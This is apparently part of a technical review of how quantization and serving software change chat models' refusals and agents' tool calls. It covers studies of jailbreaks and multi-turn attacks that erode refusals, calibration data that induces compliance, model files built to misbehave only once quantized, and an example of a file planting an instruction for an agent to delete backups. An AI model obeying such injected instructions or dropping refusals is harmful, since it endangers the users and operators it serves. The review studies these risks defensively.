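Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a crime, and test those refusals before release. People who download a quantized copy usually check only whether it still gives good answers. The agent studies above can't show whether that check is enough, because they scored tasks and tool calls, not refusals.

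*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested text quality and refusals in 51 versions of six small models. In ten versions, text quality held steady while the refusal rate fell by 11 to 68 percentage points. The six largest drops were all in AWQ and GPTQ files. Kadadekar appears to have run these files on different software from the originals, so quantization may not be the only cause.

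### The 51-version audit

The six models are Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B, Mistral 7B, and Microsoft's phi-2 (2.7 billion weights). Kadadekar, an independent researcher, ran them as GGUF files at up to seven precision levels, from 16 bits down to Q2_K, and added eleven 4-bit files made with AWQ or GPTQ.

Each version answered 735 prompts that test quality, such as summaries and coding tasks, and 468 that test safety. The safety prompts included plainly harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts worded to get around a refusal), questions that invite common falsehoods, and prompts that test for social bias. Every prompt was a single message with no prior conversation.

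Kadadekar calls a version a "hidden danger" if its quality fell by no more than 2 points and its refusals fell by at least 10. Nine versions qualified. Mistral 7B at Q2_K just missed because its quality fell by 2.1 points. The quality column shows the change in BERTScore, which measures how close an answer is in meaning to a reference answer.

| Model | Format | Quality change (points) | Refusal change (points) |
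|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |
| Mistral 7B | Q2_K | −2.1 | −11.4 |

Seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ files are in the table. Two more, both of Qwen2.5 1.5B, lost both quality and refusals, so an ordinary quality check would have caught them. The refusal changes are all multiples of 1/220, which suggests each version was tested on 220 prompts that called for a refusal. The smallest loss in the table would then be 25 refusals.

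GGUF files did much better down to about 4 bits. The next table gives the largest change in refusals, up or down, for any model in each format. Gemma 3 12B, a language model, judged the answers here. "Rejected" counts the versions that failed Kadadekar's combined safety checks.

| Format | Largest change in judged refusals (points) | Versions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 2.6 | 0 of 4 |
| Q6_K | 1.8 | 0 of 6 |
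| Q5_K_M | 2.7 | 0 of 6 |
| Q4_K_M | 2.7 | 1 of 6 |
| Q3_K_S | 8.2 | 1 of 6 |
| Q2_K | 16.4 | 3 of 6 |
| AWQ | 56.8 | 4 of 5 |
| GPTQ | 51.4 | 5 of 6 |

The two tables use different measures of refusal. The list of ten uses what Kadadekar calls direct refusal, which seems to come from matching typical refusal phrases. The two measures differ by 65 points for Mistral 7B at Q4_K_M, so Mistral's losses of 11 to 16 points in the first table are doubtful. No Q3_K_S version changed by more than 8.2 points on the judge's measure, so Llama 3.2 1B at Q3_K_S would not have reached the 10-point threshold.

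To check the judge, Kadadekar had Claude Sonnet 4, a larger model from another company, label 11,470 of the answers again. The two judges agreed on 89.9% of them, with a kappa of 0.873 (kappa corrects for agreement by chance, and 1 is perfect). Agreement was 91.1% on harmful requests, 98.0% on bias and only 73.8% on truthfulness. None of the ten versions changed category. However, two language models can make the same mistakes, and no person labelled any answers.

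Kadadekar also calculated the correlation between quality and safety scores within each of the six models, for 36 pairs of measures. In every pair, the correlation was positive for some models and negative for others. If quality and safety were unrelated, the correlations for all six models would have the same sign only about 3% of the time, so about 35 of the 36 pairs would be split by chance. The result fits the claim that quality doesn't predict safety, but the ten versions are better evidence for it.

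### Different software for different formats

The GGUF versions ran in llama.cpp through Ollama. Kadadekar used the AutoAWQ and AutoGPTQ libraries for AWQ and GPTQ. The model card for one GPTQ file, *Self-Quantized Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct (GPTQ 4-bit)* (Kadadekar, 2026), lists an evaluation script that generates text with Hugging Face's library.

The 16-bit baselines seem to belong to the Ollama group. The audit has six baselines and 45 compressed versions, 34 of which are GGUF files. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 125 v3* (2026), from Kadadekar's own research project, counts 40 GGUF versions in total, so the other six are apparently the baselines. Only four Q8_0 files count as compressed versions, so two models probably had an 8-bit baseline instead of a 16-bit one. Each AWQ or GPTQ file therefore differs from its baseline in both number format and engine.

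The chat template may also differ. Ollama applies the model's template itself, while Hugging Face's text-generation function leaves that to the script. Kadadekar doesn't state whether the script applied it. A model that receives a harmful request without the template's markers may refuse less often, regardless of its precision. The project had already encountered this problem. Three weeks before the first safety runs with AWQ and GPTQ, Banterhearts' *Conclusive Report 134-137* (2026) listed "backend-driven template divergence" among its safety topics.

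Some of the results look more like effects of a software change than of rounding. AWQ and GPTQ round weights differently, yet they gave nearly the same result within each model. Llama 3.2 3B lost 22.7 points with one and 20.9 with the other. Kadadekar treats this as a replication across methods, but the two files also share an engine and possibly a template. Quality in Llama 3.2 1B rose by more than 8 points with both methods, which a different prompt format could explain more easily than rounding.

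Some evidence points the other way. Kadadekar rejected nine of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ files. The seven hidden dangers and the two broken Qwen2.5 1.5B files are those nine, so both Qwen2.5 7B files apparently passed. The new software did not cut refusals in every model, although models may differ in how much they depend on their template. Running the 16-bit models through the same script as the AWQ and GPTQ files would separate the two causes. Kadadekar loaded 16-bit models in Hugging Face's library to study their internal states, but does not list refusal rates for them.

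phi-2 is a poor test of lost safety training for another reason. Microsoft released it as a base model, without reinforcement learning from human feedback, the stage in which chat models usually learn to refuse. Kadadekar does not discuss this. Since refusals fell by 55 points, the baseline must have refused at least 55% of the prompts, so it did have refusals to lose. They may come from chat-like passages in its training text, or from how the test recognises a refusal. Either way, the fall doesn't show that quantization erased safety training.

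The comparisons among GGUF files don't have the software problem. They show small changes down to Q4_K_M and losses of 11 to 14 points in three versions at the two lowest levels. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 140* (2026) has similar results for GGUF files that all ran on Ollama, including Llama 3.1 8B. Under long prompts built to wear down refusals, the Llama models almost never complied at Q4_K_M or above but often did at Q2_K, so a test at 8 bits would have given little warning. Qwen2.5 1.5B already complied fairly often at 8 bits, and heavier quantization amplified this failure until the model complied nearly always at Q2_K.

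### Refusals can rise as well as fall

A better-controlled study, *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026), found smaller effects, in both directions. Kaya tested Qwen2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B. For the main comparisons, Kaya made every version of a model from the same 16-bit file with mlx-lm, a program for Apple computers, and kept the chat template fixed.

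Kaya ran two tests. The forced start used 562 harmful requests. For each one, the software wrote the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, and the test measured whether the model would continue complying. The free start used 400 jailbreak prompts, and the model wrote the whole reply itself. Another language model judged whether each reply did what the prompt asked.

At 4 bits, Qwen2.5 3B continued harmful replies in 24.2% of cases, up from 18.0% at 16 bits. Llama 3.2 3B complied with 34.8% of the jailbreak prompts in the free-start test, down from 45.0%. Qwen3 4B showed no significant change in either test. The table gives the two changes in compliance in percentage points.

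| Version | Bits per weight | Qwen2.5 3B, forced start | Llama 3.2 3B, free start |
|---|---|---|---|
| mlx-lm, 8-bit | 8.50 | +0.7 | −1.3 |
| mlx-lm, 4-bit default | 4.50 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| AWQ | 4.50 | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | 4.50 | unusable file | −5.2 |
| MXFP4 (a 4-bit floating-point format) | 4.25 | −0.7 | −16.0 |
| llama.cpp, Q4_K_M | 5.00 | −1.2 | +2.5 |

The 4-bit Llama complied with fewer jailbreaks, but it also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests phrased like jailbreaks. It had become more likely to refuse requests written in that style, not better at recognising harm. Kaya did not plan this comparison in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

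Kaya's results support the claim in Kadadekar's title. Kaya measured quality by the likelihood that each version assigned to the 16-bit model's own harmless replies. Llama 3.2 3B lost less quality at 4 bits than the other two models, but its refusals changed the most. MXFP4 reduced quality the most in every model but did not change Qwen2.5 3B's behaviour. Neither the quality score nor the number of bits predicted which version's behaviour would change.

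Kaya's results do not support refusal losses as large as those in Kadadekar's audit. Kadadekar's AWQ version of Llama 3.2 3B had a refusal rate 22.7 points lower than its baseline, while Kaya's complied about as often as the original (a change of +1.0, with a 95% interval from −3.0 to +4.8). The studies used different prompts and AWQ programs, so the two figures do not directly contradict each other. But Kaya's 16-bit and AWQ versions ran on the same software, which makes it more likely that a serving difference affected the audit's result. Both studies found that Q4_K_M changed judged refusals by less than 3 points.

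In Kaya's study, only 7% to 35% of the 8-bit models' replies in the forced start matched the 16-bit model's word for word, and the judge's verdict changed on 3% to 10% of prompts. The overall rate barely moved because changes in the two directions cancelled out. If a quantized model answers a request it used to refuse, that is therefore weak evidence of a real change, which shows only in the rate over a few hundred prompts.

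The size of Qwen2.5 3B's change is uncertain. Kaya labelled 400 pairs of replies by hand and estimated a rise of 19.4 points (interval 6.0 to 33.4), while the estimate from the language model used as a judge was 6.2 points. Kaya flagged harmful content in 38.3% of Qwen's replies and the judge in 21.1%, mostly because the replies stopped after 128 tokens and the judge did not count a reply that had only begun to comply. Kadadekar's figures also warrant caution, since two models that agree may both miss the same replies.

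Kaya studied three models of 3 to 4 billion weights and preregistered the main tests only in a private repository. Other studies also found mixed results. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) covered 66 quantized versions and, according to Kaya's summary, found no method that was consistently safest. Kaya also cites a 2026 study by Prasad and Pal in which some models refused more often after quantization.

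These measurements come from models of at most 8 billion weights, except perhaps some of Kharinaev and colleagues'. Kadadekar warns against applying the audit to models of 13 billion weights or more without repeating it on them. It is unclear whether Gemma 4 31B loses refusals as Llama 3.2 1B seems to.

### Sampling settings and calibration text

Quantization methods that adjust to sample text, called calibration data, may pick up behaviour from it. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Llama-2 7B Chat and Gemma 7B Instruct, using four methods and three calibration sets of ten examples each. One set was harmless, one contained harmful requests with harmful answers, and one contained inoffensive text that encouraged the model to comply with anything.

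At full precision, Llama-2 complied with 0.3% of harmful requests. After 4-bit quantization with AQLM, a method that fine-tunes the model as it compresses, it complied with 18.5% when the fine-tuning used the harmless examples and more than 75% when it used either of the other sets. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of general answer quality, stayed close to the original (6.40, compared with 6.65), so an operator who checked only quality would have missed the change.

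AQLM and two of the other methods train the weights, but the comparison doesn't include a full-precision model trained on the same ten examples. Fine-tuning alone can weaken refusals, even on harmless data, so these figures don't isolate the effect of rounding. They show that anyone who downloads a quantized model should want to know what text its maker used to quantize it. Some figures are also unreliable. For Llama-2 quantized with LLM-QAT on the directly harmful examples, the paper's text gives 83.7% and its table gives 71.2%.

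The AWQ result is more relevant to ordinary downloads because AWQ involves no fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues raised the temperature to 0.95, which makes token choice more random. Llama-2 complied with 29.8% of harmful requests at full precision, 39.1% with 8-bit AWQ and 42.4% with 4-bit AWQ. Gemma's rate rose from 9.4% at full precision to 17.9% at 4 bits.

The change in sampling alone took Llama-2 from 0.3% to 29.8%, more than twice the further rise from quantization. Operators choose their own sampling settings, and a developer who tests refusals at one setting won't see the results at another. The full-precision model already had this failure, and quantization amplified it. The 8-bit result is harder to reconcile with Kaya's, where no 8-bit version changed significantly. Kaya's models always took the highest-scoring token, which may hide a weakness that random sampling exposes.

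Quantizing the key-value cache may weaken a model's refusals over a conversation, even if the weights are unchanged. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) describes twelve multi-turn scenarios in which a user gradually leads the model towards a harmful request. Qwen2.5 7B refused in eight of them at 16 bits, but six of those refusals disappeared with the cache at 4 bits. With only eight refusals in the sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share lost is about 35% to 97%. The result still matters for agents because their conversations are often long.

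### Why rounding might affect refusals

Several researchers think that refusals are easier to damage than other skills because they depend on a small part of the model. In support of this idea, Kaya cites findings that the first few tokens of a reply mostly determine whether a model refuses, and that one direction in its activations (a pattern across many of them) largely controls the choice. The stronger the pattern, the more likely the model is to refuse. A small error at the start of a reply could therefore determine the rest of it.

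*MOMAT* (2026), a proposal for defending quantized models against jailbreaks, attributes the damage to layers that recognise harmful input, which supposedly need finer distinctions than rounded weights can hold. Kadadekar's measurements partly support this. The neurons that responded most differently to harmful and harmless prompts took on 1.39 times as much rounding error as the others, but this happened in both safe and unsafe versions, so it can't explain why some versions failed. The refusal direction hardly moved in any version (its cosine similarity with the original stayed above 0.97, where 1 means identical).

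Another possibility is that any small disturbance weakens safety training. *Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues this and includes quantization among such disturbances, along with random noise and hardware faults. Kaya tested the idea by adding random errors of the same size as the rounding error but in a different pattern. Across six such versions of each of the two models, compliance changed by an average of +0.4 points in one model and −1.1 in the other, although single versions of Llama moved by as much as 7 points either way.

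Kaya then reversed the sign of every real rounding error. The change in compliance also reversed, to −3.0 points for Qwen2.5 3B and +3.7 for Llama 3.2 3B, though neither figure is significant by itself. Doubling the errors made the original change in compliance larger, and halving them made it smaller. The halved errors barely changed Llama's likelihood score, but the model still complied 5.8 points less often.

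The effect on refusals therefore depends on the particular rounding errors in a file, and two 4-bit files of the same model can push its refusals in opposite directions. In Kaya's experiments, the error acts more like a steady push towards one answer across many prompts than like the random noise around each decision that the previous section's margin account assumes. The two ideas are compatible, since a steady push still changes only the close decisions. Kaya cites work by Razan and Shivam (2026) in which the refusals that broke after quantization were the ones that had been weakest in the full-precision model.

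Measuring the shift in a model's activations along the refusal direction does not yet help operators. The real rounding error caused this shift in both of Kaya's models, as expected, but the shift also appeared in other versions whose behaviour stayed the same.

These errors can also be deliberate. Egashira and colleagues showed in 2024 that someone can prepare a model file that behaves well at full precision but badly once quantized.

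### Repairing refusals during or after quantization

Researchers have proposed repairs during rounding, during calibration, and after quantization. Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto take the first approach in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, giving special treatment to the weights that matter most for safety. They first tested for bias in five languages, including Turkish and Dutch, and for safety in English, Korean and Arabic, and report that quantization consistently made both fairness and safety worse. Their tests covered more languages than Kadadekar's audit, which used only English prompts. The consistent decline they report is hard to reconcile with Kaya's results, in which one model complied less often with jailbreaks after quantization.

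Calibration usually aims only to keep the model's general output the same. For one of Kadadekar's own AWQ files, a copy of the model card hosted by the inference company FriendliAI lists the calibration data as 128 samples of Wikipedia text, which contains no refusals to preserve. *Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) instead uses calibration to restore refusals weakened by earlier fine-tuning. It learns settings for each layer that keep the model's internal responses to harmful and harmless requests apart. This avoids a separate round of training, but it addresses damage from fine-tuning, not from rounding.

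Chen and colleagues repair the model after quantization. Their method, Q-resafe, uses the full-precision model to build a set of preferred and rejected answers, trains the quantized model to favour the preferred ones, and changes only the weights that matter most for safety. They report that repaired models are about as safe as the originals and lose little usefulness. For fine-tuned models, Le's *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model* proposes shifting the quantized weights back towards a region associated with safe behaviour.

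These repairs need the full-precision model or a training setup. People who download a finished GGUF file seldom have either, so their practical choice is between files. Kaya advises 8 bits where memory allows. At 4 bits, smaller groups of weights and a recipe that keeps some weights at 6 bits did not remove the change in Qwen2.5 3B. Q4_K_M did well in both Kaya's study and the audit, though Kaya tested it on only two combinations of model and prompt set, and Kadadekar rejected one of six versions.

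Kadadekar also proposes a screen that takes little compute. It measures how far the openings of a model's refusals have drifted, for example whether the model has stopped using its usual first words. Versions with a large drift then get a full safety test. The screen flagged all ten versions in the table and cleared 23 of the 45 compressed versions. Kadadekar set its weights and threshold on those same versions, so it may do worse on new ones. Counting only how many different openings the model used caught nine of the ten. If the AWQ and GPTQ files did differ in their chat template, the screen may partly detect that difference, which would still be useful to an operator.

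### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

An agent also has to resist instructions from the wrong source. Suppose the log-file agent from the first section opens a file where an attacker has written that any assistant reading it should also delete the backups. This attack is called prompt injection. Refusal training may not help, because deleting backups is not a harmful request in itself. The agent has to notice that the instruction came from a file and not from its user.

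The developers of OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, warn in their documentation that heavily quantized models are easier to manipulate in this way. No published study seems to have tested this directly by planting instructions in the files or web pages that an agent reads and comparing the same model at different precisions.

*MOMAT* nevertheless treats it as established that quantized models are far more vulnerable to prompt injection, citing a 2024 study of trustworthiness in compressed models by Hong and colleagues. *Silent Alarm* (2026), a paper on measuring how models recognise danger, cites the same study for nearly the opposite claim, that moderate 4-bit quantization sometimes preserves or improves trustworthiness. Hong and colleagues used general tests of qualities such as toxicity, fairness and privacy, so their results are weak evidence about agents that read outside content.

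The closest measurement is in Technical Report 140, where Banterhearts placed harmful requests after long stretches of harmless text. Models quantized to fewer bits complied more often, especially Qwen2.5 1.5B. But the requests were in the user's own message, so the test measured whether models refuse harmful requests. An injected instruction tests whether a model keeps track of who is speaking, and a model could get worse at one without getting worse at the other.

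Jang and colleagues' telecom agents provide slightly closer evidence, since the 4-bit Gemma 4 31B more often confused its own tools with the customer's. That is a mistake about roles, though nobody was trying to cause it. A direct test would plant the same instructions in the same files for a 16-bit and a 4-bit agent, both running on the same engine with the same template, and add an 8-bit agent to show how much the results vary by chance. The check Jang and colleagues placed in front of their tools would not stop an injected deletion, because the delete tool exists and the call is valid.

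## Kimi K2 on vLLM: tool calls lost between model and agent

An agent can also fail while running exactly the weights the developer published, because the inference engine can make errors in building the text the model reads or in interpreting the text it writes. One well-documented example is Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI with a reputation for reliable tool use. In a test of about 4,000 requests, the model made 1,286 valid tool calls on Moonshot's own service and 218 on vLLM.

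*Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a vLLM blog post by Linian Wang of Peking University, describes how the tool calls went missing. The post is undated but appeared between 22 October and the end of 2025. vLLM's *All Posts* page lists it under 2025, four entries after a post by the Agent Lightning team. The documentation of Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, links to that earlier post at an address dated 22 October 2025.

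### The first run

Wang ran Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905 on vLLM 0.11.0, using requests from a test that Moonshot publishes so that others can check how they serve its models. Each request contains a conversation and a list of tools. The engine reports why each reply ended, using "stop" when the model finished an ordinary message and "tool_calls" when the parser found a tool call. The test then checks each call against the tool descriptions and counts any that don't fit as invalid.

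| Server | Ordinary replies | Replies with a tool call | Other endings | Invalid calls | Valid calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's service | 2,679 | 1,286 | 35 | 0 | 1,286 |
| Moonshot's Turbo service | 2,659 | 1,301 | 40 | 0 | 1,301 |
| vLLM 0.11.0 | 3,705 | 248 | 44 | 30 | 218 |

vLLM produced 1,068 fewer valid tool calls than Moonshot's standard service. Moonshot's two services differed by only 15 calls, so chance can't explain this gap. Only 30 of the missing calls showed up as invalid calls. In the other 1,038 cases, the engine reported no tool call.

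Ordinary monitoring of failed requests would have missed most of this. The outcomes in vLLM's row add up to 3,997 completed requests out of 4,000, and the same number completed after the repairs, even though the original deployment lost five of every six tool calls and the repaired one recovered most of them.

### The missing marker

Wang traced the lost tool calls to three mismatches between vLLM and Kimi K2. The table shows the correct text beside the faulty text, with the model's special markers described in words.

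| Part of the text | Correct | Faulty |
|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | The user's message, then the marker that opens the assistant's reply | The user's message, then nothing |
| Earlier assistant message that contains only a tool call | The marker that opens the assistant's message, then the marker that opens its tool calls | The marker that opens the assistant's message, then `[{'type': 'text', 'text': ''}]`, then the marker that opens its tool calls |
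| Identifier of a tool call | `functions.search:2` | `search:2` |

Most of the failures came from the missing marker at the end of the prompt. vLLM builds the prompt by calling a function that comes with the model, and the argument `add_generation_prompt` determines whether that function adds the marker. Kimi's function didn't declare this argument by name but accepted it through a catch-all, which in Python takes any arguments the function doesn't name. For security reasons, vLLM passes only the arguments that a function declares by name, so it dropped `add_generation_prompt` and the prompt stopped right after the user's message. The model then continued the conversation as plain text instead of replying, which would have harmed ordinary chat as well as tool use.

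Wang found the fault by building the prompt outside vLLM and sending it to a lower-level interface that generates from raw text without applying a template. Most of the failures disappeared. The weights and the engine were the same in both runs, so the cause had to be the way vLLM applied the template. Other operators can use the same test when an agent behaves oddly. Wang adds that for the most subtle faults, only the token IDs the model receives are certain to be accurate, because two texts can look alike on screen but have different tokens.

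The fault produced no error because every component worked as intended. vLLM's filter is designed to drop undeclared arguments, Kimi's function runs without the dropped argument, and a language model will continue any text. When the model stopped, vLLM reported "stop", as it does when a model correctly answers without using a tool.

Moonshot declared the argument explicitly in the files it publishes with the weights, and Wang submitted a change that makes vLLM pass the standard template arguments even to functions with a catch-all parameter. Moonshot's fix is in the model's files, so upgrading vLLM does not install it. Operators who downloaded the model before the fix may still have the old files, and anyone using a quantized copy made from them may have the same problem.

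### The empty message and the strict parser

The empty-message fault affected only conversations that already contained a tool call. A model often calls a tool without writing anything else, so the text of that message is an empty string. vLLM converts the string to its standard internal form, a list with one empty text item. Kimi's template was written to handle a string, so it copied the list into the prompt, including the brackets and quotation marks.

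The template language raised no error because it can write out a list as text. A test that sends one question and checks the first tool call would not trigger this fault. An agent could trigger it from its second step onwards, and every later step adds another message that may contain the stray text. The corrected template checks whether it has received a string or a list and handles both.

The third mismatch was in vLLM's tool-call parser. Kimi K2 gives each call an identifier of the form `functions.name:number`, such as `functions.search:2`. To find the tool's name, the parser split the identifier at the dot and took the second part, up to the colon. The model sometimes wrote only `search:2`, which has no dot and so no second part. The parser then failed with an internal error, and vLLM discarded the whole call even though the identifier still contained the tool's name.

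An error inside the parser may not reach the agent framework. vLLM's documentation includes a sample parser for people writing their own, which returns a result with no tool calls and the model's entire output as ordinary text. A framework that receives such a result can't tell whether parsing failed or the model made no tool call. In the first run, nearly all requests completed, so lost calls evidently reached the test as ordinary replies.

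Moonshot's engineers told Wang that the model left out the prefix because it tends to imitate identifiers in other styles that appear earlier in the conversation. This could happen when an operator switches an agent to Kimi K2 partway through a conversation that another model started. Moonshot's service avoids the problem by renaming every earlier identifier to the official style before the model reads the conversation. Wang recommends that operators do the same, and also proposed a more tolerant parser. The first two repairs also made faulty identifiers rarer, because the model followed its instructions more reliably when the prompt was correct.

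Mistral's models have a similar rule for tool-call identifiers. According to vLLM's documentation, the template for Mistral 7B accepts only identifiers of exactly nine digits, and vLLM generates longer ones. The template raises an error for these, so operators noticed the problem. vLLM now supplies an adapted template that keeps only the last nine digits. Kimi's identifiers were not checked on input, so the mismatch showed up only as a missing tool call.

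### Results after the repairs

Wang repeated the test with the updated files. The post's table lists 1,007 valid calls and 318 invalid ones for this run, but its text gives 971 and 316. The table below adds the totals and shares calculated from each pair.

| Run | Valid calls | Invalid calls | All calls | Valid share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, first run | 218 | 30 | 248 | 87.9 |
| vLLM after repairs, post's table | 1,007 | 318 | 1,325 | 76.0 |
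| vLLM after repairs, post's text | 971 | 316 | 1,287 | 75.4 |
| Moonshot's service | 1,286 | 0 | 1,286 | 100.0 |

The post does not explain the difference. Its claim of a 4.4-fold improvement matches 971, while its percentages match 1,007, so it probably combines figures from two runs. The conclusions are the same with either figure.

The last column is the post's schema accuracy, the share of tool calls that are well formed and pass validation against the tool descriptions. It fell from 87.9% to 76.0% as the deployment improved, so an operator comparing the two deployments on this measure alone would have chosen the broken one. Schema accuracy covers only the calls that the engine reports, and the engine reported very few in the first run.

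The post's other main measure, trigger F1, covers the decision to call a tool at all. EvalScope's *k2 verifier*, a version of the test in an open-source evaluation package, describes it as agreement with Moonshot's own service. Precision is the share of vLLM's tool calls that came on requests where Moonshot's service also called a tool. Recall is the share of Moonshot's calls that vLLM matched. F1 is their harmonic mean:

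F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision was 81.96% and recall was 85.24%, for an F1 of 83.57%. These percentages imply that the two deployments agreed on about 1,086 calls, while vLLM made about 239 that Moonshot's service did not and missed about 188 that Moonshot's service made.

Some of that disagreement is normal, because a model that samples tokens at random won't always make the same decision twice, and the measure treats Moonshot's choice as correct even when calling a tool was optional. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* lists an expected similarity of at least 73% at a temperature of 1.0 for Kimi K2 Thinking, a later model in the family. That threshold may not apply to the older model, but it suggests that an F1 of 83.57% is weak evidence of any remaining fault.

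Wang concludes that the repairs brought Kimi K2 on vLLM in line with expectations, but the schema accuracy is harder to excuse because about one call in four was still invalid. An agent that needed five valid calls in a row would finish about 25% of the time, assuming that errors are independent and any error ends the task. Agents that can retry would do better.

### Errors that Moonshot's service prevents

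Many of the remaining errors were calls to tools that the request did not offer. In Wang's example, the model called an image-generation tool that appeared earlier in the conversation but was not on the current list. Wang calls this a known weakness of the model. Moonshot's service prevents such calls with the Enforcer, a component that uses constrained decoding to allow only the names of tools in the current request. vLLM had no equivalent at the time.

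Moonshot's record of zero schema errors therefore reflects its service, including the Enforcer and the renaming of old identifiers, and doesn't show how often the model alone would make these errors. Someone who downloads the weights gets a model that still makes them, without the software that kept them out of Moonshot's results.

This complicates the distinction between amplified and new failures. By the definition used here, a call to a missing tool is a new failure for Kimi K2 on vLLM because the reference deployment never shows one. However, neither vLLM nor quantization created the model's tendency to make such calls. The developer could measure that tendency by testing the model with the Enforcer turned off, but outsiders who test only the public service can't. The three mismatches that Wang repaired are different because Moonshot's service didn't have them.

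The evidence for this account is incomplete because Wang gives no breakdown of the 316 or 318 errors, and the post has no results from Moonshot's service without the Enforcer. Some of the errors may come from other faults in vLLM. The difference also appeared with another model, Kimi K2 Thinking, in a test from 15 November 2025. On vLLM, 1,856 of 2,128 calls were valid (87.2%), while Moonshot's service again had no invalid calls.

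The same reasoning applies to Jang and colleagues' Gemma 4 agents, which called the customer's tools at both 16 and 4 bits. If the reference deployment had used an enforcer, both agents' invalid calls would have looked new.

### What constrained decoding changes

MLC's *XGrammar-2* (2026) describes a constrained decoding library that vLLM and SGLang both use for strict tool calls. The library turns tool descriptions into rules that each new token must satisfy. MLC states that the library's first version guaranteed fully correct structure with almost no slowdown.

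Constrained decoding guarantees that a tool call has valid structure, but the model can still choose the wrong tool. Suppose the log-file agent once had a third tool, for archiving files, that the framework has since removed. An unconstrained model might try to call it, get an error, and tell the user that it can't archive anything. Under constrained decoding, a model that has already written the marker opening a tool call must choose one of the remaining tools, which list and delete files. If it chooses the delete tool, the call is valid and runs.

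Moonshot's perfect schema accuracy doesn't measure how often such substitutions happen, because a call to the wrong tool counts as valid if the tool exists and the arguments fit. For tools with irreversible effects, it may be safer to return an error to the model, as in the check that Jang and colleagues tested. This takes an extra attempt, but the error shows the model that the tool is missing and gives the operator a record of the mistake.

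Groq, another company that hosts Kimi K2, now returns an error when its parser detects a failed attempt to call a tool, so that the user's software can repeat the request. According to a reply in *Moonshotai/kimi-k2-instruct-0905 errors with tool calls*, a thread on Groq's forum, the company had made the parser more aggressive in detecting these failures and was still working on constrained decoding.

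### Has vLLM gained the missing safeguard?

vLLM has gained part of it. In January 2026, the vLLM developer mgoin (2026), in *Initial structural_tag support for tool calling*, proposed a way to constrain only the arguments of a call and leave the model free to write its own markers and reasoning first. The proposal covered requests that force a tool call. It left out requests where the model decides for itself, because some tests had begun to fail, and those are the requests that agents usually send.

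vLLM then merged a broader change, *feat* (Seven-Streams, 2026), on 4 May 2026. It uses XGrammar's ready-made rules for the tool-call formats of several model families. The contributor, Seven-Streams, tested it on two Qwen models with simple questions from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark of tool calls.

| Model | Questions | Correct calls, unconstrained (%) | Correct calls, constrained (%) | Valid structure, unconstrained (%) | Valid structure, constrained (%) |
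|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 100 | 90.0 | 94.0 | 93.8 | 100 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 400 | 81.6 | 90.8 | 91.3 | 100 |

The 35B model's gain in correct calls is too large to be due to chance, but the 27B model's gain of four questions could be. Each question offers only one tool, so we can't tell from them whether constrained decoding pushes a model towards the wrong tool. Seven-Streams had tested only some small models for lack of servers, and acknowledged during review that the change would break if an operator chose a constrained-decoding library other than XGrammar.

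The new behaviour was off by default in May. By late August, vLLM's documentation listed the global switch as on by default, but ordinary requests still need a tool marked "strict" and a parser that supports the feature. Otherwise the output is unconstrained, as it was in Wang's test. The documentation describes a constraint on arguments, but doesn't state whether the engine also blocks the names of tools that are not on the list, which Kimi K2 had been generating.

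A separate change proposed to vLLM fixes requests that force Kimi to call a tool, but deliberately leaves behaviour unchanged when the model can choose whether to call one. Ordinary requests to Kimi K2 on vLLM without strict tools therefore still lack the protection that Moonshot's service applies.

Dynamo, NVIDIA's serving layer that can run on top of vLLM or SGLang, has a different default and constrains tool calls unless the operator changes the setting. NVIDIA's *structural tag* explains how to turn this off or return to the earlier policy, which constrained only some of the calls the model chose to make, such as calls to tools marked strict. Two operators with the same weights and vLLM release can therefore get different rates of invalid calls if only one of them runs Dynamo.

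### Parser faults in 2026

The safeguards have also caused faults. A few days after vLLM merged Seven-Streams' change, a project collaborator pointed out that the change had switched off the previous method of forcing tool calls for the Qwen3-Coder parser, one of the most widely used. The new method was not yet on by default, so requests that required a tool call no longer worked correctly. In such cases the model would probably answer in text when the framework expected an action. The collaborator mentioned a follow-up change.

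At the end of May, the vLLM contributor Ace Eldeib described a conflict between constraints in the same code. If an operator turned on strict tool calling and also requested replies in a fixed format, vLLM rejected the request because it accepts only one constraint at a time. Eldeib reproduced the fault with Kimi K2.6. His proposed fix keeps the constraint on tool calls and drops the one on reply format, so the request succeeds, but some operators may not notice that vLLM no longer enforces their format.

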